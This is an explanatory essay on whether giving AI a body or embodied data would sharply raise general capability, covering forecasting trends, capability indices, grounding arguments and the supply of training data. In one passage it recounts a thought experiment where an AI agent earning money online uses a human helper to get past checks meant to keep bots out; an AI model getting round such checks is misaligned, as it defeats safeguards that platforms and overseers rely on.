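# Embodiment and new data sources: would giving AI a body, real or simulated, make it much more capable?

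## What is claimed, and how a radical gain would show

In artificial intelligence research, a system is embodied if it has sensors and effectors through which it acts in a world and perceives the results. Its body can be a robot with cameras and a gripper, or a character it controls in a video game. Some researchers argue that AI would gain greatly in general capability if it learned from a body, or from the kinds of data a body produces. General capability here means performance across many kinds of task, most of them not physical, such as reasoning, mathematics, coding and science. Others expect embodied training to improve robots but little else.

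The disagreement matters to anyone who plans around the pace of AI, because many forecasts extrapolate existing trends. For example, in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, extended trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and used them to project performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. If a body or a new source of data caused a sudden rise in capability, such forecasts would predict later capabilities years too late, and any law or safety plan timed by them would also come too late.

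### How language models and robots learn

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and outputs a prediction of what comes next. During training, a program cuts a passage at some point, compares the model's prediction with the text that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. One passage yields many examples, as Potter notes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), because the program can cut it in many places. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

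Developers then add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a reward signal. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a checking program scores each answer, and the update makes the successful approaches more likely next time. Neither stage involves a body. The model learns about the physical world second-hand, from what people have written about it. Part of the dispute is how much grounding a system can get from text alone. Grounding is the connection between symbols, such as words, and the things outside the symbol system that they stand for. A person's use of the word "heavy", for instance, is usually grounded in having lifted something.

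Embodied data record perception and action together. In one case that Potter describes, a person remotely controls a pair of robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass, which engineers call teleoperation. While the arms move, a computer logs the robot's state and the images from its cameras. Each training example is one instant from that log. The input is the camera frames and the robot's state, such as the angle of each joint, and the target is the next action, such as the joint angles that followed. Suppose the operator moved the elbow from 41 degrees to 43. If the model predicts 47, it is off by four degrees, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error, just as it would after a language model guessed the next word wrong.

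This procedure is called behavioural cloning. It is a form of imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded actions. Robots can also learn by reinforcement. The arm tries to pour, each attempt is scored on whether it fills the glass or wets the table, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Much data about the physical world falls outside the definition. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, a survey of 438 articles, that the text and images used to train the first large pretrained models in robotics contained "no interactions with the physical world". Those models helped a robot recognise objects and interpret requests, but a hand-engineered controller still determined its movements. Ordinary video shows change over time but does not record the commands or forces that caused it. Egocentric video, filmed from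 the viewpoint of the person doing a task, comes closer to meeting the definition, and it counts as embodied data when a tracker has also recorded the person's hand movements.

Embodiment can be physical, in the real world, or simulated, in a world that a computer calculates. In a simulated version of the pouring task, software works out how the arms respond to each command, what the cameras would see and where the water goes. Developers can run many copies at once, with no spills to clean up. But the simulation only approximates the real world, and liquids and friction are hard to approximate well. Roboticists therefore care about sim-to-real transfer, which means getting a skill learned in simulation to work on a physical robot. This transfer may not matter for general capability. If play in a simulated world made a model better at planning or at physics problems, the gain would be real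 even if the model never controlled a physical robot.

### Four claims

People who say that AI "needs a body" may mean any of four things:

1. Necessity: general intelligence is impossible without a body.
2. Physical skill: embodied data makes better robots.
3. Spillover: training on embodied data also improves performance on non-physical tasks.
4. Jump: embodied data would raise general capability well above the existing trend, delivering years of ordinary progress at once.

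Robotics companies act on the physical-skill claim every day. A good robot demonstration supports only that claim, though it is easy to take as support for the others on the list.

Gains from training on robot data may not spill over to other abilities. A network could learn to turn camera frames into joint angles without changing anything it uses for algebra. It could even get worse at algebra, since computing power spent on robot logs is not available for text. Such specialisation is common enough that Epoch AI warns users of its capability index that highly specialised models may score low "despite being very capable within their domain".

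It also doesn't follow that embodiment is necessary, because something can be useful without being indispensable. Flight simulators make pilots better, but people learned to fly before simulators existed. Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on its size and speed. Robot data might raise a model's science score by half a percentage point, which would be real spillover but too small to matter to a forecaster.

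The remaining claims are also more independent of one another than they look. A jump in general capability requires spillover, because most of general capability is not physical. It does not require a body to be necessary, since a body might just help systems reach sooner the abilities that text-trained systems would have reached anyway. Even if a body is necessary, and systems without one stall at some point, systems with one might still improve slowly. Influence can also run from general capability to robots. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra proved able to control robots directly.

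### A yardstick for general capability

Judging whether AI has become "much more capable" requires a measure of capability. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are poor measures because models soon score near 100%, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI currently fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

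*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which governs how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' benchmark scores, with no difficulties set by hand. This works because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks, which also makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

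The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

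The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a record on release from then until June 2026. The rate was 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. If extended, the line passes 168 on November 12, 2026.

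### What would count as a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies meant to inform expectations about AI, provides an established measure for jumps. It expresses a discontinuity as the number of years by which an advance arrived early. This is the improvement since the last data point divided by the previous yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year when a new invention took it to 800. The 200 extra units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years went by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and a longer one large.

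The same arithmetic works on the ECI. Suppose the best model scored 161 half a year ago and a new one, trained partly on robot data, scores 173. At the trend of 14 points a year, the 12-point gain equals 0.86 years of progress. Subtracting the half year that passed leaves the new model about 0.36 years ahead of trend, which is about four months, or 5 points. A moderate discontinuity requires ten years of progress at once, which would put a model 140 points above trend. By comparison, the whole industry gained 36 points in the more than three years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

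A four-month gain from embodied data would be hard to distinguish from the usual scatter using the index alone. The 90% interval around a single model's score is often about 6 points wide, and the range Epoch AI's trend gives for a record-setting model in mid-November 2026 is 164.5 to 174. Ordinary releases do land near the edges of that range. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, of November 11, 2026, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, some five months ahead of the trend line.

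At the other extreme, the index could not measure a very large gain precisely. A model 140 points above trend would score close to 100% on nearly every test in the index, and models with widely different capabilities get the same score near that ceiling. Epoch AI could report that something extraordinary had happened, but would need harder tests to measure the size of the gain.

Many gains between those extremes would be both valuable and worrying. Two years of progress at once, or 28 points, would disrupt most plans despite falling far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. That threshold is useful mainly because past technologies have been measured against it. AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to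 contain one. Some jumps were enormous. Nuclear weapons represented about seven thousand years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Neither of the two AI cases reached the ten-year threshold. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 victory in the ImageNet competition helped start the deep-learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of trend, although only two years of earlier results were available to define that trend. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 also contain no ten-year discontinuity.

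The claim that a body would cause a jump also resembles an argument discussed in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). According to that argument, intelligence rests on a single simple insight, so progress would leap once somebody found it. The same reasoning applies if the missing piece is a body instead of an insight. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare, so anyone who expects one must explain why intelligence would be different. It found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but treated the question as open.

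In that analysis, AI Impacts also excludes measures that go from zero to something, because any first success is infinitely far ahead of a trend that was flat at zero. The first robot to clear a stranger's kitchen table unaided would be such a case. It might be a great event for robotics, but it wouldn't show whether general capability had jumped, which can be judged against a long record of earlier progress.

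The ECI suits this purpose because none of Epoch AI's 59 benchmarks is a robot task. The closest are tests like PIQA, a set of written questions about everyday physical situations, and BALROG, in which models play games. A model that learned only to fold laundry should gain almost nothing on the index, but its score would rise if it also became better at proofs. The index has the same faults as its tests. Developers can train towards particular benchmarks, and high scores do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

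### What a clean test of spillover needs

To detect spillover, an experimenter can start with two copies of the same partly trained model. The experimenter trains one further on embodied data and the other, the control, on different data with the same amount of computing power, then tests both in mathematics, coding, science or another non-physical subject.

Leaving out any part of this design makes the result unreliable. Extra training of almost any kind tends to help, so the effect of unequal computing power can be mistaken for a benefit of robot data. The control arm guards against a similar mistake. Suppose a model scores 64 on a reasoning test before the extra training and 71 after training on robot recordings. If a copy trained on more text instead scores 70, only one point of the seven-point gain is due to the robot data. And if the tests concern where objects sit in a picture or which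 way a cup will tip, a good result shows that the model learned about the physical world, which is closer to physical skill than to the spillover in dispute.

The choice of control data determines what the experiment tests. Comparing robot recordings with more text shows whether the recordings are a better use of computing power than what developers already do. Comparing them with the same video, minus its record of actions, shows whether any gain comes from the actions or from the images alone. Advocates of embodiment need a favourable result from this second comparison, because a model can learn from video without having a body. To show a jump in capability, the experimenter would have to repeat the experiment with larger models and more data, and see whether the gap between the models trained on robot recordings and the controls widens or closes.

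Commercial releases rarely come near this standard. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) acknowledges that when reasoning models arrived, several changes in training and use happened within the same few months.

Theory and findings about people and animals bear mainly on necessity, because a capable mind that lacks some sense or limb counts against the need for it. Neither can measure how much a machine would gain. Controlled experiments can measure spillover, though usually in models well below the frontier. Scaling studies can measure how fast robot skill grows with data, but not whether other abilities grow with it. The record of released systems can show a jump in capability, but not which of several simultaneous changes caused it.

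## Arguments that intelligence needs a body

The claim that intelligence needs a body is older than language models. Its first defenders in AI were criticizing symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with, and some of their arguments are weaker against systems that learn. Later writers criticized language models directly. Almost all of these arguments, if sound, would show that a body is necessary, but not how quickly a system with a body would improve.

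### Arguments from skill and evolution

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the last edition of his 1972 book, that a computer without a body can never have common sense. He started from skilled coping, the fluent way people drive, cook or talk without consulting rules. Using a rule requires judging that it fits the situation, and if that judgement also follows a rule, it needs a further rule, and so on without end. In his view, people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and long practice make the relevant features of a situation stand out, while a computer has only facts and rules.

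Symbolic AI did run into this kind of trouble. Programs of the 1970s could reason about toy bricks on a table, but *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026), a defence of embodiment, notes that the approach proved fragile and seemed to need a vast stock of knowledge for even rough common sense. Neural networks learn differently. A language model isn't given rules for conversation but adjusts its parameters over many examples, which is more like practice than instruction. Dreyfus's argument therefore applies to such a model only with the further premise that bodily practice alone can teach what is relevant. If that were true, text-trained models of any size would keep failing in everyday situations that nobody has written about.

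In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from evolution that perceiving and moving are the hard parts of intelligence. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Because perception and movement took nearly all of that time to evolve, Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and move. He also drew on his own robots, which got around by reacting directly to their sensors, with no central model of their surroundings. He concluded that researchers should build complete mobile creatures first and add higher abilities in layers.

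Brooks's argument comes closest of the older ones to predicting a jump in capability. If reasoning is simple for a machine that can already perceive and move, general capability should rise quickly once robots master those skills. But his premises also imply that competent robots should have come before machines that reason well, whereas GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, when no robot could do ordinary housework in a stranger's home. The time evolution took to produce an ability is also a poor measure of its difficulty, since our ancestors were not selected for skill at mathematics.

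The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks at the time with *Intelligence without Robots*. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the environment must be physical. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper and need less specialist skill. Today's coding agents, which edit files, run programs and read the error messages, work in this kind of environment.

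In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, another roboticist, observed that computers handle chess and mathematics easily but struggle to grasp a cup, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people, despite the enormous computation they require, because evolution refined them over perhaps a billion years. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are not yet good at it, and a machine needs relatively little computation to compete with them.

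Moravec's paradox is an argument for a body only if abstract thought depends on the older sensory and motor machinery. The paradox itself is no evidence that it does, since a machine that plays excellent chess but cannot pick up the pieces suggests that a system can have one ability without the other. Moravec's explanation does predict that robots will lag behind text-based systems, but that prediction concerns physical skill. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition, and that vision models have learned concepts such as gravity from visual data alone. They concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that embodied experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

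### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the best-known argument in 1990, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Imagine trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols. The argument has four steps:

1. The symbols in a computer have no meaning in themselves. They are shapes that a program manipulates.
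2. Defining symbols by other symbols does not help, because the definitions go round in a circle.
3. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something that is not a symbol.
4. The only thing that can supply it is the ability to recognise and handle what the symbols refer to, which takes senses and some means of acting.

It follows that a system must have a body, or something close to one, for its words to mean anything to it. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Not every word needs a direct link to the world. In a later exchange, Harnad's *Vector Grounding?* (2023) puts the minimum at around 1,000 words, from which a learner could learn the rest of the dictionary through definitions alone. Harnad thinks a language model would have a chance of meaning what it says if it were also an autonomous robot that could learn to recognise and handle the things those 1,000 words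 name.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), the most developed reply, accepts that the problem also applies to language models, which compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. But it rejects Harnad's solution, because linking the word "football" to stored sensations of kicking links one internal state to another and does not explain how either comes to be about footballs. On its account, the important kind of grounding is referential grounding, the relation by which a state refers to something in the world.

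Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of representation. First, a state must carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible, because a state favoured for carrying information can sometimes fail to carry it.

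They argue that language models can meet both. The text they learn from is written by people who live in the world, so it carries information about the world. Most people also learn indirectly about some things, such as enriched uranium, which they know only from what others have said or written. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its success depends on how the world is, and the internal states that help it succeed persist because of the information they carry. If so, a body isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if a separate controller does all the moving.

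Coelho Mollo and Millière make the point with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and every movement they make from birth. A network trained to predict such recordings from millions of people would link words to sensations as richly as anyone could want. But it would still be learning from records of other people's lives, as a language model does. They add that such a network would have far more information about the structure of the world, and might well speak better than a language model. So on their account, bodily data could be very useful even if it is unnecessary for meaning.

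Harnad is not persuaded, because a blind person can learn about colour from sighted people only by having grounded enough other words through touch, hearing and movement. Learning from testimony has to start from something else, and Harnad thinks that starting point must be inside the learner. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is enough for the chain of testimony to connect to the world somewhere, even outside the learner. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that only referential grounding links a representation directly to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

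Some critics say the symbol grounding problem never arises for language models. Reto Gubelmann, in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), traces it to the theory that thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols, each of which must be assigned a meaning. If meaning instead lies in how speakers use words under shared norms, there are no inner symbols that need meanings. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), which is about robots that develop their own symbols, had already called the problem ill-posed on similar grounds. This reply works against Harnad's 1990 formulation, which targeted symbolic AI, but less well against his later one, which concerns what a system can recognise and handle and doesn't assume anything about inner symbols.

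Harnad's argument is of little use for forecasting because it predicts almost nothing about performance on text. Harnad grants that ChatGPT can do a great deal but maintains that no later version will mean anything by its words while it remains a text system. A higher score in mathematics would not count against this claim. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks the corresponding question on the other side of the debate, whether language models might be just as successful without referential grounding. If they might, then neither side's claim is about capability, and a proof that meaning requires a body would not help predict what a machine without one will fail to do.

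### The octopus and the limits of text

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen a coconut, or anything else on land, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers.

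Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. The octopus, like a language model, receives only the expressions. They argue that it cannot work out the intentions from the expressions alone, so no amount of text can teach meaning. The octopus might manage small talk, but they expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never encountered the objects involved.

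Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models already gave plausible answers to such questions. One possible explanation is that form and meaning are not cleanly separable. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened and to put words for closely related things near each other, so the arrangement of text reflects how the world is arranged. In an experiment they cite, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, although it had learned from text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think such a match is enough for a model's words to refer to things in the world, because some mapping between two structures nearly always exists. But the match does show that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story suggests.

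In their retelling, Coelho Mollo and Millière stipulate that the castaways never notice the switch. This rescues the argument, but it also removes the prediction that the octopus would fail, since the octopus now performs perfectly. Even in the original version, the octopus lacks access to something besides messages. Photographs or a chance to ask questions might supply that, so the premises don't show that it needs a body in particular.

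*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) describes five increasingly wide "world scopes" from which a system could learn, starting with small curated collections of text and expanding to the written internet, perception, action in an environment, and social interaction. From the premises that people communicate successfully because they share experience of the world, and that writers leave out much of what their readers already know from that experience, the paper concludes that progress in language understanding requires moving to the wider scopes. One of its test questions is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system that had handled all three would have learned about weight, texture and peel.

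Current language models can discuss that question in detail because people have written a good deal about fruit and baseballs. This weakens the example more than the proposal. Bisk and colleagues accept virtual environments, so they are recommending access to perception and action, not necessarily a physical body. They predict that each wider scope will improve language ability in ways that more text cannot, which a controlled experiment can test. They do not estimate the size of the gain, so even a clear success would not show that embodiment makes AI much more capable.

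### Recent position papers

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue for two conclusions that are easy to run together. One is that general intelligence cannot emerge without a body. They admit that AI has matched people at many separate intellectual tasks without one, and rest the claim on three considerations:

- General-purpose robots are the application most people want from AGI, and a robot has to understand the body it occupies.
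- Even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the load.
- Language describes reality selectively. To say that a banana is ripe enough to eat relies, in the end, on people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm.

The first argument makes a body necessary by definition, since controlling a body obviously requires one. The second shows that a planner needs certain information, but that information might come from a floor plan. In the banana example, somebody had to taste the fruit, but it didn't have to be the speaker, just as most people rely on others to know which mushrooms are poisonous.

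Tan and Jaiswal also expect that only a robot working for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions would persuade most researchers that AGI had been achieved, because there is no agreed test for it and good exam results had not persuaded them. They may be right about researchers, but this doesn't mean that a system needs a body to learn. Developers could train it on text and images and give it a body only for the demonstration.

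Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, focus on learning by acting. They argue that a language model, which learns from a fixed collection of data assembled by other people, picks up correlations without causes and has no stake in whether its statements are true, which is why it makes things up. An agent that acts can find out what its actions cause, gather the data it lacks, and discover affordances, which are the uses an object offers a particular body, such as a chair for sitting. If the agent must also keep itself running, it has a reason to care about truth. They conclude that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards AGI.

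If Paolo and colleagues are right, a model that learns continually from the results of its own actions should make things up less and adapt better than one trained on a fixed dataset. Researchers could test this without a robot, because the paper's definition of embodiment covers anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its environment, including a network router that adapts to traffic. Paolo and colleagues rate social media recommendation algorithms as closer to embodiment than language models are, and foresee personal assistants that would count as embodied "within a symbolic realm". A language model that learned continually from running code might meet their standard without having a body in the ordinary sense.

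### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan use the opposite definition, in which embodiment means physical presence in space and a simulated body does not count. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. None of the four requires a physical body, so they conclude that intelligence does not require one either, though it must be grounded in some environment that behaves consistently.

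Language models have the least trouble with prediction. They predict text extremely well, and Ma and Narayanan hold that this requires neither a body nor grounding.

For Ma and Narayanan, an agent has motivation if it has a goal and a way of ranking situations as better or worse. They see survival as just one long and difficult goal, and think a rich digital environment could provide goals that are just as long and difficult. This works if a reward signal counts as motivation. Paolo and colleagues would say it does not, because an agent that only pursues an assigned score doesn't care about anything. Ma and Narayanan anticipate this objection and answer that caring is part of human intelligence, not of intelligence as such. The two sides are using different concepts, and a forecaster can side with Ma and Narayanan, because a system that earns its reward by proving theorems has still proved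 them even if it doesn't care about anything.

The argument is weaker for causality. They hold that an agent learns causes by intervening and seeing what changes, and that it can do this in any environment with consistent rules. That seems right for causes within that environment, but an agent that learns what happens when it deletes a file has not learned what happens when it drops a glass. Their evidence is that language models perform better with tools such as search engines and calculators, but this could be because the tools supply answers, not because the models have learned anything about causes.

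Ma and Narayanan have the clearest examples for learning from experience. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Ma and Narayanan also list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it learned mainly from structures that scientists had already measured in laboratories, so it is not an example of learning by trial and error.

Even if each of the four properties is available without a body, one system might not be able to have them all at human breadth. Ma and Narayanan try to fill this gap with a thought experiment in which a language model on a server is told to earn a sum of money and does so by selling code fixes and small programs online. The example is believable, but the agent relies on a human helper to transfer the money and get it past checks meant to keep bots out. The helper contributes no ideas but does provide a body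 and a legal identity.

Their argument nevertheless succeeds against the strict claim that intelligence is impossible without a physical body, at least for anyone who accepts the four properties as a definition. It has little force against Tan and Jaiswal or Bisk and colleagues, who count virtual environments as well as physical ones. It also leaves open whether a body is the quickest route to intelligence in practice. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect that artificial intelligence "will likely arise *first* from embodiment", because a comparably rich digital world is hard to build. A separate argument is that a body provides rich enough data to make it the quickest route, and researchers such as David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued this about experience in general.

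### Why necessity would not imply a jump

If someone proved that no system without a body could score above 200 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the forecast would stay the same until models reached that limit. The leading model stood at 174 in November 2026 and the trend is 14 points a year, so that would take a little under two years. Systems with bodies could then pass 200, but we couldn't tell from the proof how fast they would improve. They might continue at 14 points a year or slow to two. A ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden jump of 140 points, equal to ten years of progress at the current rate.

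A proof that intelligence needs a body would imply a jump in AI capability only if the lack of a body were already holding AI back and every other ingredient were in place. One sign of this would be a capability index that flattened while computing power and data kept growing, but the index has not flattened. It contains no robot tasks, so it could miss a limit on physical skill, but such a limit would not hold back mathematics or coding.

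The second condition looks doubtful too. Brooks's robots had bodies more than thirty years ago and never became generally intelligent, so a body is not enough. Advocates often agree. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary "but not necessarily sufficient" for general intelligence. Its main evidence is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. Those examples are also all alive and made of cells, so they cannot show which of these features matter for intelligence.

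### How many researchers hold the view

The best available figures come from a survey accompanying AAAI (2025), the report of a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The survey was answered by 475 AI researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Respondents chose which themes to comment on, and 31% picked embodied AI. Of these, 75% agreed or strongly agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. When asked about robotics as opposed to simulated worlds, 52% called it useful for embodied AI research and 20% called it essential.

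These numbers support the argument less than they appear to. About 147 people answered the questions on this theme, and AAAI warns that they were self-selected. The 75% is therefore roughly 110 people, or 23% of everyone surveyed. The survey also asked whether embodiment was important, not whether it was necessary, so a researcher who thinks a body matters only for building better robots could agree.

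The panel's chapter is inconsistent about whether intelligence needs a body. In the summary, the panel writes that advocates of embodied AI consider the coupling of body and environment essential to real intelligence, but only in "situated agents", which have to act in a particular environment. Later, the panel writes that agents with bodies can learn and test causal models of the world, but that a body is sufficient for this ability and not strictly necessary. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a review of proposed requirements, finds good support for embodiment in research on human thinking and child development, but treats it as a more disputed requirement than grounding or causal reasoning.

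## Arguments from the supply and richness of data

Even if intelligence does not need a body, AI might improve faster with new kinds of data. Some researchers argue that little unused text is left. Others argue that text omits some information, or that an agent can discover some things only by acting.

### The limited supply of text

Language models improved largely because developers trained bigger ones on more text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion figure is about a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

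The estimate is a large upward revision. In 2022, Epoch AI put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little drop in performance, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

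Epoch AI now gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how they split computing power between bigger models and more data. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed amount of computing power, and at that ratio the text lasts until 2028. But companies often use more data than this because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta used about ten times the optimal amount for one of its Llama 3 models. At five times the optimal amount, the text runs out in 2027, and at a hundred times, it would have run out in 2025.

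Running out of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep enlarging their models while the amount of text stayed fixed, and Epoch AI estimates that this would let them use up to 100 times more computing power before the gains level off. It thinks progress after 2030 will depend on something new, such as text written by AI, other kinds of data, or methods that learn more from less data. It expects these efforts to succeed.

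Embodied data could help relieve a data shortage, but the supply is small so far. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, says that robotics firms now train on millions of hours of egocentric video. Epoch AI counts a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, so a million hours comes to about 108 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of the text stock. Ordinary video is far more plentiful, and AI can generate text without any recording. Relieving a shortage would only let AI capabilities continue on their existing trend. To exceed that trend, models would have to learn more from the new data than they do from text.

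### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that AI can learn more from visual data than from text. A big language model trains on about 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, from Economist Writing Every Day, quotes him concluding that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

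The arithmetic is right. LeCun puts the optic nerve's capacity at about one megabyte a second, so two eyes deliver two:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

The estimate of reading time is also about right. At six bytes a word, 10^14 bytes is about 17 trillion words, which would take roughly 380,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

The inputs are less certain. Finxter's *A 4-Year-Old Child Has Seen 50x More Information Than the Biggest LLMs!* reports an earlier version of LeCun's claim, that the child had seen 50 times more data than the largest models. That figure assumed 20 megabytes a second from the eyes and a smaller training set. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes the 10^14 bytes as all the text on the internet, but at four bytes a token this is 25 trillion tokens, about a twelfth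 of Epoch AI's estimate.

The newer figures also undermine the conclusion. If the child and the model have taken in the same amount of data, quantity can't explain why models understand the physical world less well, as a 50-fold gap might have. The difference must lie in what the data is about or in how the brain learns from it.

Bytes are a poor measure of information. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025) that each new image is so similar to the previous one that it adds little. Text holds more information per byte because people have already condensed it. "Glasses break when dropped on tiles" takes up fewer than 40 bytes and sums up a great many accidents. At Epoch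 AI's rate of 30 tokens a second, the child's four years of vision come to 1.7 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's text. That rate is a rough accounting rule, but counting tokens instead of bytes changes the result so much that the comparison can support little.

LeCun answers that redundancy is useful. A system learns by predicting one part of its data from another, which is possible only if the parts are related, and perfectly compressed data would look like noise. This explains why a system can learn from video, but not why it would learn more from video than from text, and in practice systems have learned less from video. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before simple prediction turned out to work so well for text, and that video is much harder.

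A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame. A model trained to predict pixels tends to average the possible futures into a blur. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each frame into a compact description and predicts the next description. The description can leave out unpredictable details, such as exactly how leaves flutter. Training has to prevent the system from giving every frame the same description, which would make prediction trivial. LeCun is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company built on this approach, in what The Next Web calls a $1 billion bet. Fei-Fei Li, another well-known AI researcher, founded World Labs, whose product Marble generates explorable 3D scenes from text prompts. Quartz nevertheless calls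 such work "a side bet" compared with the tens of billions of dollars going into language models.

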